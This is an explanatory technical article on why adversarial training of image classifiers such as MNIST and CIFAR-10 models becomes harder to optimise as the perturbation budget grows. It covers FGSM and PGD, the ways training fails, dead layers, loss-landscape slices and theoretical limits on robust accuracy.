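# Why adversarial training becomes harder to optimise as the perturbation budget grows

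## Adversarial training and the size of the perturbation budget

Adversarial training teaches machine-learning models, most often image classifiers, to resist inputs deliberately altered to make them fail. At every training step, an attack searches for a small change to each image that raises the model's error, and the model then learns from the changed image instead of the original. The experimenter sets the maximum size of the change in advance, and this limit is called the perturbation budget, written ε. A budget of zero gives standard training on unaltered images. With a higher budget, the model must resist larger changes, and when the budget passes a certain size, training begins to fail.

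### Classifiers, losses and learning rates

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as the pixel values of a picture, and returns a score for each possible label. It predicts the label with the highest score. In a neural network, the scores depend on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights, collectively written θ.

The loss measures how bad the scores are, given the right label. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which converts the scores into probabilities and takes minus the logarithm of the probability on the right label. With ten labels, a model that spreads its probability evenly has a loss of log 10, about 2.30, while a confident right answer has a loss near zero.

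Training lowers the average loss over a collection of labelled examples. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights θ gives the rate at which the loss changes as each weight increases, so a short step in the opposite direction lowers the loss. Each step replaces θ with θ − η∇θ(loss), where the learning rate η scales the step. A very low learning rate makes progress slow, but a very high one can overshoot because the gradient describes the loss only close to the current weights. In practice, each step uses a small random batch of examples, a method called stochastic gradient descent (SGD), and one pass through all the data is an epoch.

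### Adversarial examples and the two norms

The gradient of the loss can also be computed with respect to the input pixels, with the weights held fixed. It then shows which changes to the image would raise the loss fastest. An adversarial example is an input altered, within the budget, to raise the model's loss. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed how GoogLeNet, an image network, classified a photograph by moving each pixel value by 0.007, a difference too small to see.

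Goodfellow and colleagues began their explanation of why small perturbations can fool a network with a linear model, which multiplies each input coordinate by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker shifts every coordinate by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum rises by εmn, where n is the number of coordinates and m is the average size of a weight. The total effect grows with n, even though no coordinate moves by more than ε. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 coordinates, so a shift of 8/255 in each moves the sum by about 96m. They argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen.

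A perturbation budget requires a way to measure the size of a change. Let δ be the change, a list of numbers with one entry per coordinate. Its l-infinity norm, ‖δ‖∞, is the largest absolute entry, so an l-infinity budget of ε lets the attacker change every coordinate at once, each by at most ε. The l2 norm, ‖δ‖₂, is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared entries. An l2 budget limits the combined change across all coordinates. With ε = 0.5, the attacker may change one coordinate by 0.5, or all 3,072 by about 0.009 each. Values of ε in the two norms are therefore not comparable. For example, changing all 3,072 coordinates by 8/255 gives δ an l2 norm of 1.74.

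### The min-max objective

Goodfellow and colleagues already trained on adversarial examples, weighting the loss on the clean picture and the loss on the altered one equally. Adversarial training in its present form comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who dropped the clean half and made the worst case itself the thing to minimise. For N training examples the objective is

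minimise over θ:  Lε(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ max { ℓ(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ) : ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε }

Here xᵢ is the i-th training input and yᵢ its label, δᵢ is the change the attacker makes to that input, ‖·‖ is the chosen norm, ℓ is the loss on one example and θ is the weights. The adversarial loss Lε(θ) is the average over the data of the highest loss the attacker can cause within the budget ε. Searching for the worst δᵢ at fixed weights is the inner maximisation, and adjusting the weights is the outer minimisation. At ε = 0 the attacker cannot change the input, so L₀ is the standard training loss. A small Lε guarantees that the average loss is small under every allowed attack, including attacks not yet invented.

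The inner maximisation has no exact solution for a deep network, so everyone approximates it. Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method (FGSM) treats the loss as linear in the input. The best l-infinity change to a linear function pushes every coordinate by the full ε in the direction of its gradient's sign, which gives

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(θ, x, y))

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and looks at the gradient afresh each time:

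xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

The step size α belongs to the attack and is separate from the learning rate of the weights. The projection Π returns the input to the budget after each step. For the l-infinity norm, it clips each coordinate to the range from xⱼ − ε to xⱼ + ε, where xⱼ is the original value. Mądry and colleagues start PGD from a random point within the budget.

It takes experiments to judge how close PGD comes to the true maximum. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times from random points around individual test pictures. The runs ended at many altered pictures that were far apart but had nearly the same loss. They concluded that better maxima, if there are any, are hard to find with gradients alone. Their adversarial training used budgets of 0.3 on MNIST (handwritten digits) and 8/255 on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), so the result is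 not direct evidence about larger budgets.

### One training step

For each training step on CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues first move every picture in a batch to a random point within 8/255 of the original. They then run seven steps of PGD with α = 2/255, keeping the weights fixed, and use the loss on the altered pictures to take one gradient step on the weights. They compute a new attack for the next batch against the updated weights. Each update thus requires seven gradient computations with respect to the inputs and one with respect to the weights, compared with one in total for standard training. On MNIST they used 40 attack steps of 0.01.

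The weight update holds the altered inputs fixed, even though the worst input depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem, a classical result about functions defined as a maximum, justifies this. If the loss is differentiable in θ with a continuous gradient, and exactly one change δ* attains the maximum, then the gradient of the maximum with respect to θ equals the gradient of the plain loss at x + δ*. The shift in the worst input as the weights change therefore has no first-order effect on the maximum loss.

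Neither condition holds exactly in practice. PGD may stop at a local maximum, so *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) treats the theorem as not strictly applicable. Common network components such as the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, also have kinks. Mądry and colleagues argued that training practically never lands on a kink, and that a local maximum is still the true maximum over some smaller set of changes.

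The problem is harder when several changes tie for the maximum. The slope of the adversarial loss in any direction is then, by the theorem, the largest of the slopes at the tied inputs. A step that lowers the loss at one of them can raise it at another, which raises the adversarial loss. Mądry and colleagues had stated as a corollary that the gradient at any one maximiser yields a direction of descent. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre and colleagues, 2023) gave a counterexample in which the step raises the adversarial loss at any learning rate. Latorre and colleagues also proposed a corrected direction that made robustness rise faster early in training on CIFAR-10. But they found that the usual PGD recipe still did better for networks with ReLUs and batch normalisation (a layer that rescales activations using batch statistics), and they had no theory to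 explain why. Holding the inputs fixed is best regarded as a rule that works at the usual budgets but lacks a complete proof.

### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every change within the budget. Nobody can compute robust accuracy exactly for networks of useful size. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) point out in *RobustBench* that the problem is NP-hard even with a single layer. Researchers instead run an attack and measure the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly. This share is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack might have caused more errors. A reported robust accuracy means little without the attack and the budget.

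The accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' wide CIFAR-10 network depends heavily on the attack. The table shows the percentage of test images classified correctly, and all the attacks in it use a perturbation budget of 8/255.

| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.2 | 32.7 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| On FGSM examples | 90.3 | 95.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| On PGD examples | 87.3 | 56.1 | 50.0 | 45.8 |

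The network in the second row would look almost perfectly robust if it were tested only with FGSM. Even when a network is actually robust, its measured accuracy falls somewhat under stronger attacks. The MNIST model in the same paper, for example, has 93.2% accuracy against 40 steps of PGD and 89.3% against 100 steps with 20 restarts.

Croce and colleagues evaluate models on a common scale with AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in a fixed order, each applied only to the inputs on which the earlier attacks failed. The first entry on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard, a 2024 model trained with 300 million additional synthetic images, has a clean accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71% at 8/255.

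### Customary budgets, and what counts as large

With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the customary l-infinity budget is 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255, about 0.031, on CIFAR-10. Some papers keep the 0 to 255 scale and write the CIFAR-10 budget as ε = 8. Croce and colleagues use an l-infinity budget of 4/255 on ImageNet and an l2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10. Budgets varied more in the early years. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, lists FGSM tests on ImageNet with budgets from 2 to 32 on the 0 to 255 scale.

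These values follow the principle, stated by Croce and colleagues, that the true label should stay the same for every input within the budget. MNIST can have a budget nearly ten times that of CIFAR-10 because its pixels are almost all black or white, and a digit remains legible when they turn dark and light grey. A network can also exploit these near-binary pixels, an option it doesn't have with photographs. Mądry and colleagues found that the first layer of their robust MNIST model had become little more than a few thresholds on pixel brightness, which remove small changes before they reach the rest of the network.

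The customary values are still conventions. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) reports that simple detectors identified AutoAttack's images at 8/255 almost perfectly, and therefore calls that budget unrealistically strong. There is also a hard limit at ε = 0.5, where an attacker can turn any image into the same uniform grey and no classifier can do better than guessing. Mądry and colleagues used this argument to dismiss an earlier report of 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7, which had relied on FGSM alone.

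A large budget is one well above the customary value for its dataset but below the point where the task becomes impossible. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*, Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban (2020) studied budgets up to about 0.4 on MNIST, where 0.3 is customary, and budgets of 16/255 and 32/255 on CIFAR-10, where 8/255 is customary. One reason to train at such budgets is that a model's robustness does not extend far beyond its training budget. In their comparison, an MNIST model trained at 0.3 had a robust accuracy of 91% at 0.3 and 15% at 0.4. A CIFAR-10 model trained at 8/255 fell from 53% at that budget to 18% at 16/255 and 1% at 32/255. However, when Shaeiri and colleagues trained directly at larger budgets on MNIST, they could not reduce the training loss once the budget exceeded about 0.35.

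### A model with one weight

Nobody can write down a deep network's adversarial loss as a formula, so Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, illustrate it with a model small enough to plot. The model has one weight, θ, and one training input, x = 1. Its loss is log(1 + exp(θx)), the logistic regression loss for an example of the negative class. The model gives the positive class a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−θx)), so a more negative θ lowers the loss. On the unaltered input the loss is log(1 + exp(θ)).

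Now let the attacker replace 1 by 1 + δ with |δ| ≤ ε. (With one coordinate, the l-infinity and l2 norms are both the absolute value.) The exponent becomes θ(1 + δ) = θ + θδ. Since the loss rises with the exponent, the attacker wants θδ as large as possible, and the largest value is ε|θ|, which δ = ε takes when θ is positive and δ = −ε when θ is negative. The adversarial loss is therefore

Lε(θ) = log(1 + exp(θ + ε|θ|))

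FGSM finds this worst input exactly, in one step, because the exponent is linear in the input. Liu and colleagues also give the general version for a weight vector w and a label y of +1 or −1, log(1 + exp(−y·wᵀx + ε‖w‖)). The norm on w is the dual of the attacker's norm (the sum of absolute weights for an l-infinity budget). The one-weight formula is the case y = −1. The corresponding formula in Goodfellow and colleagues' paper also multiplies the ε term by y, which gives the right sign only for the positive class.

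Liu and colleagues draw the curve for θ between −2 and 2, with budgets of 0.6 and 1.2. Some of its values:

| θ | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0 | 0.127 | 0.313 | 0.693 | 1.313 | 2.127 |
| ε = 0.6 | 0.371 | 0.513 | 0.693 | 1.784 | 3.240 |
| ε = 1.2 | 0.913 | 0.798 | 0.693 | 2.305 | 4.412 |

All three curves pass through log 2, about 0.693, at θ = 0, where the model ignores its input and the attack has no effect. For θ > 0, a larger budget makes the curve steeper. For θ < 0, the worst input is 1 − ε, so the exponent is (1 − ε)θ. With ε = 0.6, the attacker can shrink the input to 0.4 but cannot change its sign, so the loss still falls towards zero as θ becomes more negative, but more slowly than without an attack. With ε = 1.2, the worst input is −0.2, so the loss also rises as θ becomes more negative, and its minimum is at θ = 0.

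Both adversarial curves have a corner at zero, where the slope jumps by ε, from (1 − ε)/2 just to the left to (1 + ε)/2 just to the right. The slope goes from 0.2 to 0.8 for the smaller budget and from −0.1 to 1.1 for the larger.

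## How training fails when the budget is raised

Researchers use "failed to converge" to describe at least four different outcomes of adversarial training. A model can stay at chance level from the first epoch. It can learn something and then settle at a high loss. It can learn well but still have large gradients at the last update, so its weights are still changing when training ends. Or it can diverge, with the loss climbing because the learning rate is too high. Accuracy alone often cannot distinguish these outcomes, because a run that diverged and a run that never learned can both end at chance level.

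An experimenter can distinguish most types of failure using the training log, provided it records the adversarial loss on the training set, the gradient norm (the l2 length of the gradient with respect to the weights) and the distance the weights travel. To identify divergence, they also have to repeat the run at a lower learning rate.

| Outcome | Adversarial training loss | Gradient norm | Movement of the weights |
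|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at chance | about 2.30 with ten classes, from the start | small | little, from the start |
| Settles at a high loss | falls, then levels off far above zero | small, averaged over the data | little between late epochs |
| Keeps moving | falls, possibly to a low value | large up to the last update | continues to the end |
| Diverges | climbs or jumps | large or erratic | large, but normal at a lower learning rate |

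A model that assigns equal probability to ten labels has a loss of 2.30, whatever the perturbation budget. A model that is slow to start learning can have the same loss for a while, so the decisive check is to feed the trained model different images. If it gives identical scores for all of them, it is a constant classifier. This check does not show how the model became constant. One possibility is that training at a high learning rate diverged within the first few hundred updates and the model then stayed constant.

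### Runs that stay at chance level

The plainest case comes from MNIST. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, retrained Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network at ten l-infinity budgets from 0.1 to 1.0. They used 40 steps of PGD and set the step size to 2ε/40, so that the attack could cross the whole budget whatever its size. They then tested each model against the attack it had trained on (accuracies in per cent):

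| Budget | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 to 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 99.38 | 99.00 | 98.16 | 11.35 | 11.35 | 11.35 | 10.28 | 11.35 |
| Robust accuracy | 95.53 | 92.65 | 91.14 | 11.35 | 11.35 | 11.35 | 10.28 | 11.35 |

When the budget rises from 0.3 to 0.4, the model's accuracy falls to roughly chance, even on unaltered digits. From 0.4 upwards, clean and robust accuracy are identical to the last decimal, as they must be for a model that gives every image the same label, since no attack can change its predictions. The values also fit this explanation, because the 10,000 MNIST test images include 1,135 ones and 1,028 sevens, so always answering "1" scores 11.35% and always answering "7" scores 10.28%.

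Only the result at 0.4 counts as a failure of training. At 0.5 and above, no classifier can beat guessing, because the attacker can turn every image grey. At 0.4, Shaeiri and colleagues later obtained 90% robust accuracy by starting from weights already robust at 0.3, so a good classifier existed that training from scratch had failed to find. The visibility of the distortion at such budgets, which Sharma and Chen thought made all the failures understandable, therefore does not explain the one at 0.4.

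In *SAT*, Sitawarin, Chakraborty and Wagner (2021) report the same collapse at a budget of 0.45. Their adversarially trained MNIST model returned the same scores for every image, and its clean and robust accuracy were both 11.22%. They write that changing the optimiser, learning rate or random seed can sometimes get a stuck run to learn, but no combination of these let them train effectively at 0.35 or above. In the same experiment, three methods that begin with easier adversarial examples reached between 54% and 66% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Sitawarin and colleagues think a non-smooth loss surface probably caused the collapse. The MNIST comparison supports the weaker conclusion that the order of easy and hard examples in training determines whether the model learns at all.

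### Runs that settle at a high loss

Shaeiri and colleagues found that the training loss on MNIST stayed high when the budget exceeded about 0.35. They trained a small convolutional network (one that slides small filters across the image) from random weights for 30 epochs. They used Adam, an optimiser that scales the step for each weight using running averages of its past gradients, with a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 128 images. The attack was PGD with a step size of 0.05, and it took twenty steps at a budget of 0.4. They had the same difficulty above about 16/255 on CIFAR-10, using SGD to train ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, for 150 epochs.

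Since the loss was high on the training images themselves, overfitting cannot be the explanation. Either no good weights existed or the optimiser did not find them, and to find out whether the recipe was at fault Shaeiri and colleagues changed it in many ways, keeping MNIST and a budget of 0.4:

- Glorot initialisation, which scales the random starting weights to the width of each layer;
- SGD at learning rates of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, with and without momentum (which carries part of each step over into the next one);
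- Adam at the same three learning rates;
- seven batch sizes, from 16 to 10,000;
- ResNet-18, a much larger network, with several of these optimiser settings;
- other settings of the PGD attack.

None of these changes produced a robust model. Nor did starting from the weights of a network that had already learned the clean images.

A low training loss means little unless the attack comes close to the true maximum loss within the budget. Replacing PGD with FGSM did bring the loss down, and training at 0.4 appeared to succeed, but the resulting model suffered from gradient obfuscation: its input gradients no longer pointed towards the inputs that would fool it. A PGD run at 0.5 that started from robust weights had a similar problem. The model had about 80% accuracy against the attack used in training, 30% against PGD with 1,000 smaller steps, and between 14% and 20% when the attack followed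 the actual gradient instead of its sign. Training with a finer attack raised the final training loss from 0.6 to 1.2, which is still far too low. No model can do better than guessing at 0.5, so the true adversarial loss cannot fall below about 2.30.

Shaeiri and colleagues searched widely for a working recipe, but not exhaustively. Apart from the ResNet-18 runs, they changed one ingredient at a time, and their lowest learning rate for Adam was 0.001. Liu and colleagues successfully trained an MNIST network at a constant budget of 0.4 using Adam with a learning rate of 0.0001. Its robust accuracy was 91.4% against 50 steps of PGD and 80.4% against Square Attack, a gradient-free random search that was the most damaging attack they tried. They also trained for 100 epochs instead of 30 and used attack steps of 0.01 instead of 0.05, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the learning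 rate. But it does show that a budget of 0.35 is the limit of a particular recipe, not of random starting weights in general. Sitawarin and colleagues, however, found no working combination at 0.35 or above, which is evidence for a more general limit, and nobody has run the two recipes side by side.

For the failed runs, Shaeiri and colleagues plotted the change in training loss from one epoch to the next and the l2 distance between the weights at the end of consecutive epochs. They concluded from the plots that training had converged, because the loss and the weights had stopped changing. They describe the result as a local Nash equilibrium, a point where no small change to the weights lowers the loss and no small change to the attack raises it. On this reading, a few more epochs would not have helped, because training had already settled on a poor solution.

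There is stronger evidence that the run had stopped than that it had stopped at a local minimum. Weights also stop moving on a plateau, where the gradient is tiny although no minimum is near. Lowering the learning rate also makes the weights move less, and the CIFAR-10 schedule cut the rate tenfold after 50 epochs and again after 100. Confirming a local minimum would require measuring the full gradient and the curvature at the final weights.

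Training on CIFAR-10 also fails differently from training on MNIST. Sitawarin and colleagues adversarially trained a 20-layer residual network at three budgets and tested it with AutoAttack. Clean accuracy fell from 80.7% at 8/255 to 63.7% at 16/255 and 41.7% at 24/255, while robust accuracy fell from 45.2% to 23.8% and 15.2%. On Imagenette, a set of larger photographs from ten ImageNet classes, a 34-layer network had 49.1% clean and 28.0% robust accuracy at 16/255, and 42.6% and 21.1% at 24/255. Guessing among ten classes gives about 10%, so all these networks had learned something, and they belong with the runs that settle at a high loss. Part of that loss is unavoidable because a larger budget makes the task itself harder, and the accuracies alone do not show how much of it a better optimiser could remove.

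### Small gradients early, large gradients late

Liu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with budgets from zero to 8/255. Over the first 2,000 weight updates, they recorded the gradient norm on each batch, the error on attacked training images and the distance of the weights from their starting point. At large budgets the gradients were smaller, the weights stayed near their starting point and the error took longer to fall than at small budgets.

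The one-weight model from the previous section gives a simple reason why training fails when the budget is raised. Training starts near θ = 0 and has to move to negative θ, where the loss is lower. Just to the left of zero, a budget of 0.6 cuts the slope of the loss from 0.5 to 0.2, so the gradient pushes θ towards the solution less than half as strongly. Deep networks are more complicated, but the usual initialisation schemes also give them random starting weights close to zero. There, the attacker can cancel much of the signal that would tell the classes apart.

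Small early gradients show that training has started slowly, but not that it has failed. The largest CIFAR-10 budget in these measurements was the customary 8/255, and Liu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 at that budget to about 45% robust accuracy by the end of an ordinary run. Small gradients indicate that the model is stuck at chance only if they stay small and the training error does not change.

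During the last 2,000 updates, the order reversed. The gradient norm was almost zero with standard training and rose with the budget. Liu and colleagues found the same pattern on MNIST over the first and last 500 updates. They concluded that the weights of a model trained at a large budget are still fluctuating when training ends.

One reservation concerns what the late measurement contains. The gradient ĝ from a random batch differs from the gradient g over the whole training set, and the two are related on average by

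E‖ĝ‖² = ‖g‖² + σ²

where E stands for the average over random batches and σ² is the variance between batches. In standard training a large network can fit nearly every image, so the gradient of each single image shrinks and σ² shrinks with it. Under attack, the network usually leaves many training images with a sizeable loss. Different batches then pull the weights in different directions, and ‖ĝ‖ stays large even at a point where g is zero. Liu and colleagues plotted the batch gradient, which cannot separate this noise from a full gradient that fails to vanish. They also gave a theoretical reason to expect the full gradient to stay large, based on abrupt changes in the worst-case input.

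Liu and colleagues' finding is compatible with Shaeiri and colleagues' observation that the weights had stopped changing, because the two groups studied different kinds of training run. At a budget of 0.4 on MNIST, Shaeiri and colleagues' model had learned almost nothing and stopped changing. Liu and colleagues' model had over 90% accuracy against PGD, and its gradients remained large. Calling both "failure to converge" hides the fact that the second model is useful. It also hides the fact that a remedy for weights that keep moving, such as a smaller final learning rate, would not help a network that cannot leave its starting point.

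Dependence on the learning rate distinguishes divergence from the other failures. In Liu and colleagues' MNIST runs with a perturbation budget of 0.4, divergence appeared at high learning rates but not at low ones.

### Dead layers and small networks

One way a network can become a constant classifier is through dead neurons. Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and a constant called the bias, then passes the sum through the ReLU. If the sum is negative for every training image, the neuron outputs zero for all of them and is called dead. Its weights stop changing because the ReLU is flat for negative inputs, which makes their gradient zero.

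A network can work with many dead neurons, but not with a whole layer of them. Liu and colleagues describe what happens when every neuron in a layer is dead for every training image. The layers before it stop learning because no gradient passes back through it. The layers after it receive only zeros, so their output is the same for every image. At best, these later layers can adjust their biases until the output matches how often each label occurs. The most common digit in MNIST is 1, and six of the seven constant models in Sharma and Chen's table predicted 1 for every image. That is consistent with a dead layer, but any constant classifier fitted to the same labels would tend to make the same prediction. The training loss does not help identify a dead layer either, because matching the label frequencies lowers it only from 2.303 to about 2.301.

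Adversarial training favours dead neurons because a neuron that always outputs zero is unaffected by an attack. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work which found sparser weights and activations in adversarially trained ReLU networks. A larger budget increases the benefit of shutting neurons off, and a narrow layer has fewer to lose before all of them are dead. As an illustration, if each neuron died independently with probability one half, a layer of eight would die completely once in 256 runs, and a layer of 64 practically never. Real neurons share their inputs and do not die independently, but narrow layers are still more fragile.

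Experiments consistently show that small networks are affected most. Mądry and colleagues trained networks of increasing capacity on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using clean images, FGSM examples and PGD examples. The small networks learned nothing meaningful from PGD examples, although networks of that size can learn from clean images. *Robust Sensible Adversarial Learning of Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (2022) reports that ordinary adversarial training of a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 collapsed at SGD learning rates of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.05, while a modified method with milder adversarial examples did not.

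The usual explanation is that robustness requires more capacity. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) says that a robust classifier needs a much more complicated decision boundary, so PGD training is useless for low-capacity models and improves as capacity grows. On this account, the small network fails because no setting of its weights would do well.

Liu and colleagues have evidence against that account, at least on MNIST. They varied the width of LeNet, a small convolutional network, at a budget of 0.4. Their normal version has 32 and 64 filters in its two convolutional layers. Training at a constant budget failed with 8 and 16 filters and with 4 and 8, but the same networks reached competitive robust accuracy when the budget rose gradually from zero. Good weights therefore existed for the narrow networks, but training at the full budget did not find them. Liu and colleagues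 also cite work that produced small robust networks by pruning large ones, which means removing weights after training. Extra width seems to help partly by making good weights easier to find, although a small enough network must still lack capacity.

Dead layers cannot fully explain the failures at 0.4. ResNet-18 has connections that carry a block's input around the block's layers, so a signal can still get past a single dead layer inside a block. ResNet-18 still failed, although Shaeiri and colleagues had chosen it because they believed it had enough capacity.

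### The loss along a straight line

To see what might lie between random weights and a good solution, Shaeiri and colleagues plotted the adversarial loss along the straight line that joins a run's initial weights θ₀ to its final weights θ₁:

θ(α) = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁, for α between 0 and 1

The line runs from the network's initial weights at α = 0 to its final weights at α = 1. They computed the loss at 200 points along it, on a batch of 512 training images, for standard training and for MNIST budgets of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The curve was convex for small budgets, meaning that its slope never decreased as α increased, but became non-convex as the budget grew. They suggested that at a large budget, gradient descent from random weights may have trouble reaching weights with a low adversarial loss.

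A one-dimensional slice is only weak evidence for that suggestion. Let d = θ₁ − θ₀ be the direction of the line and H the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. Where these derivatives exist, the curvature of the plotted curve is dᵀHd. A negative value proves that the loss surface is not convex at that point, but a positive value does not rule out negative curvature in other directions, and a network has as many independent directions as it has weights. Standard training often succeeds on non-convex surfaces, so non-convexity alone does not explain why a run fails.

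Gradient descent also does not follow the straight line. In a horseshoe-shaped valley whose floor slopes gently from one end to the other, the line between the two ends crosses a ridge, but a ball can roll along the floor without going uphill. A bump in the slice therefore doesn't rule out an easy route around it. Even when a slice slopes down all the way, the gradient at the start may not point along it.

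For the budget of 0.4, Shaeiri and colleagues describe the end point of the line only as the final trained weights. If those weights came from a run that started from random initialisation and failed, the line leads to a poor solution, and we can't use it to learn about the route to a good one.

They also plotted a slice for a run that started from weights robust at 0.3, and this curve was close to convex. It was even closer to convex when they recomputed it with a more accurate attack, which used 200 PGD steps of size 0.005. So some of the unevenness in such plots can come from an attack that misses the worst input rather than from the adversarial loss itself.

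## Budgets for which a constant answer is the best one

A training run that produces a constant classifier has failed only if another classifier would have had a lower adversarial loss. When the budget is large enough, the attacker can erase the difference between the classes, so no classifier does better than one that ignores its input. Changing the learning rate, starting point or schedule cannot help at such a budget. To attribute a collapse to the optimiser, one has to show that the budget was below this limit.

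### Two points that the attacker can merge

Shaeiri and colleagues give the smallest example, which has two equally likely points, x₁ with label +1 and x₂ with label −1, at most ε apart. A classifier can label both correctly if there is no attacker. But an attacker can move x₁ exactly onto x₂, so any classifier that labels x₂ correctly fails on the attacked x₁. The best possible robust accuracy is therefore 50%, and a constant answer achieves it.

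Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, call two examples adversarially indistinguishable if the attacker can reach some common input from both. Under an l-infinity or l2 budget of ε, this happens whenever the examples are at most 2ε apart in that norm, because the attacker can move both to their midpoint. If the examples have different labels, any label the classifier gives the midpoint is wrong for at least one of them.

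At distances between ε and 2ε, a constant answer still has the best robust accuracy, but other classifiers can match it. One such classifier answers +1 everywhere within ε of x₁ and −1 elsewhere. It classifies x₁ correctly under every attack and x₂ correctly when unaltered, so it has 50% robust accuracy and 100% clean accuracy. Once the distance is ε or less, every classifier with the best robust accuracy gives x₁ and x₂ the same label.

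Training minimises cross-entropy rather than the number of errors, but the same limit applies. Let p be the probability that the model gives to +1 at the midpoint. The adversarial loss is at least −log p for x₁ and at least −log(1 − p) for x₂, so the average loss is at least log 2. A model that gives each class probability one half everywhere achieves this minimum. The calculation is harder for general data, and *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) notes that earlier work computed sharp limits for error counts but rarely for losses such as cross-entropy.

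Bhagoji and colleagues' theorem covers whole datasets with two classes. Two examples of opposite classes can be paired if the attacker can perturb them into the same input, and each example can belong to at most one pair. Under attack, any classifier gets at least one example in each pair wrong. If the classes are the same size and the largest possible pairing covers a fraction m of each, the lowest robust error a classifier can achieve is m/2. A constant classifier has a robust error of 1/2, so it is optimal only if m = 1. A single pair in a dataset of thousands makes perfect robustness impossible, but a constant classifier is still far from optimal.

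### Gaussian classes and black-and-white pixels

Real classes are clouds of points, and the simplest model of a cloud is a Gaussian distribution. Shaeiri and colleagues consider two equally likely Gaussian classes with centres μ₁ and μ₋₁ and the same standard deviation σ in every direction. For an l2 budget of ε, they find that the lowest possible robust error is

Φ( (2ε − D) / (2σ) ), where D = ‖μ₁ − μ₋₁‖₂

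and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The best classifier puts a flat boundary halfway between the centres. The attacker moves each input by ε straight towards the boundary, which has the same effect as moving each centre by ε.

When the centres are four standard deviations apart, the flat boundary has an error of 2.3% without an attack, 15.9% at ε = σ, 30.9% at ε = 1.5σ and 50% at ε = 2σ, which is half the distance between the centres. At larger ε its error exceeds 50%, so a constant answer does better.

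Shaeiri and colleagues assume that the best classifier has a continuous decision boundary. Bhagoji and colleagues prove the result without that assumption, for Gaussians with any shared covariance and for other norms. The limit is half the distance between the centres, measured in the attacker's norm. For an l-infinity budget, that is half the largest difference between the centres in any single coordinate. If the coordinates are independent with equal variance, solving their optimisation problem shows that the attacker can remove the difference between the centres in every coordinate where it is at most 2ε. The classifier has to rely on the remaining coordinates, and there are none left when ε reaches the limit.

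Shaeiri and colleagues' second model is closer to MNIST. Every pixel is either −1 or +1, and the more likely value of each pixel depends on the class. An l-infinity attacker with a budget below 1 cannot change the sign of a pixel, so a classifier can recover the original image by replacing each pixel with its sign. The lowest robust error therefore equals the lowest clean error. At a budget of 1, the attacker can set every pixel to zero, and the lowest robust error jumps to 50%.

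With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the pixel model's error jumps at ε = 0.5, the limit at which every image can become the same grey. Below 0.5, raising the budget does not increase the lowest achievable error in this model, whereas the Gaussian error keeps rising up to the limit. If MNIST matched the pixel model exactly, every failure below 0.5 would be due to training or the network's capacity. The match is only approximate because real digits have some grey pixels and some ambiguous shapes.

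### When zero weights are optimal in a linear model

A linear classifier gives class j the score wⱼᵀx, where wⱼ is a list of weights. Liu and colleagues proved that, for such classifiers with K classes, setting all the weights to zero minimises the adversarial loss when the budget is above some threshold. Zero weights give every class the same score, so the classifier is constant.

The first half of the proof starts from the fact that zero weights have a loss of log K whatever the input and the budget. For any other weights W, the adversarial loss never decreases as the budget grows. If no multiple of W has a lower loss than zero weights at one budget, none does at any larger budget, so the set of directions in which training cannot improve on zero weights expands as ε increases.

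The second half has to show that this set eventually includes every direction. For an input x with label y, Liu and colleagues choose the class m whose weights differ most from w_y in the dual norm ‖·‖*, and find that zero is at least as good as W once ε exceeds

( log(K − 1) − (w_m − w_y)ᵀx ) / ‖w_m − w_y‖*

This threshold depends on the weights W. With three or more classes, log(K − 1) is positive, so dividing it by ever smaller weights makes the threshold grow without bound. No single budget exceeds the threshold for all W, so the argument as written doesn't quite establish the theorem.

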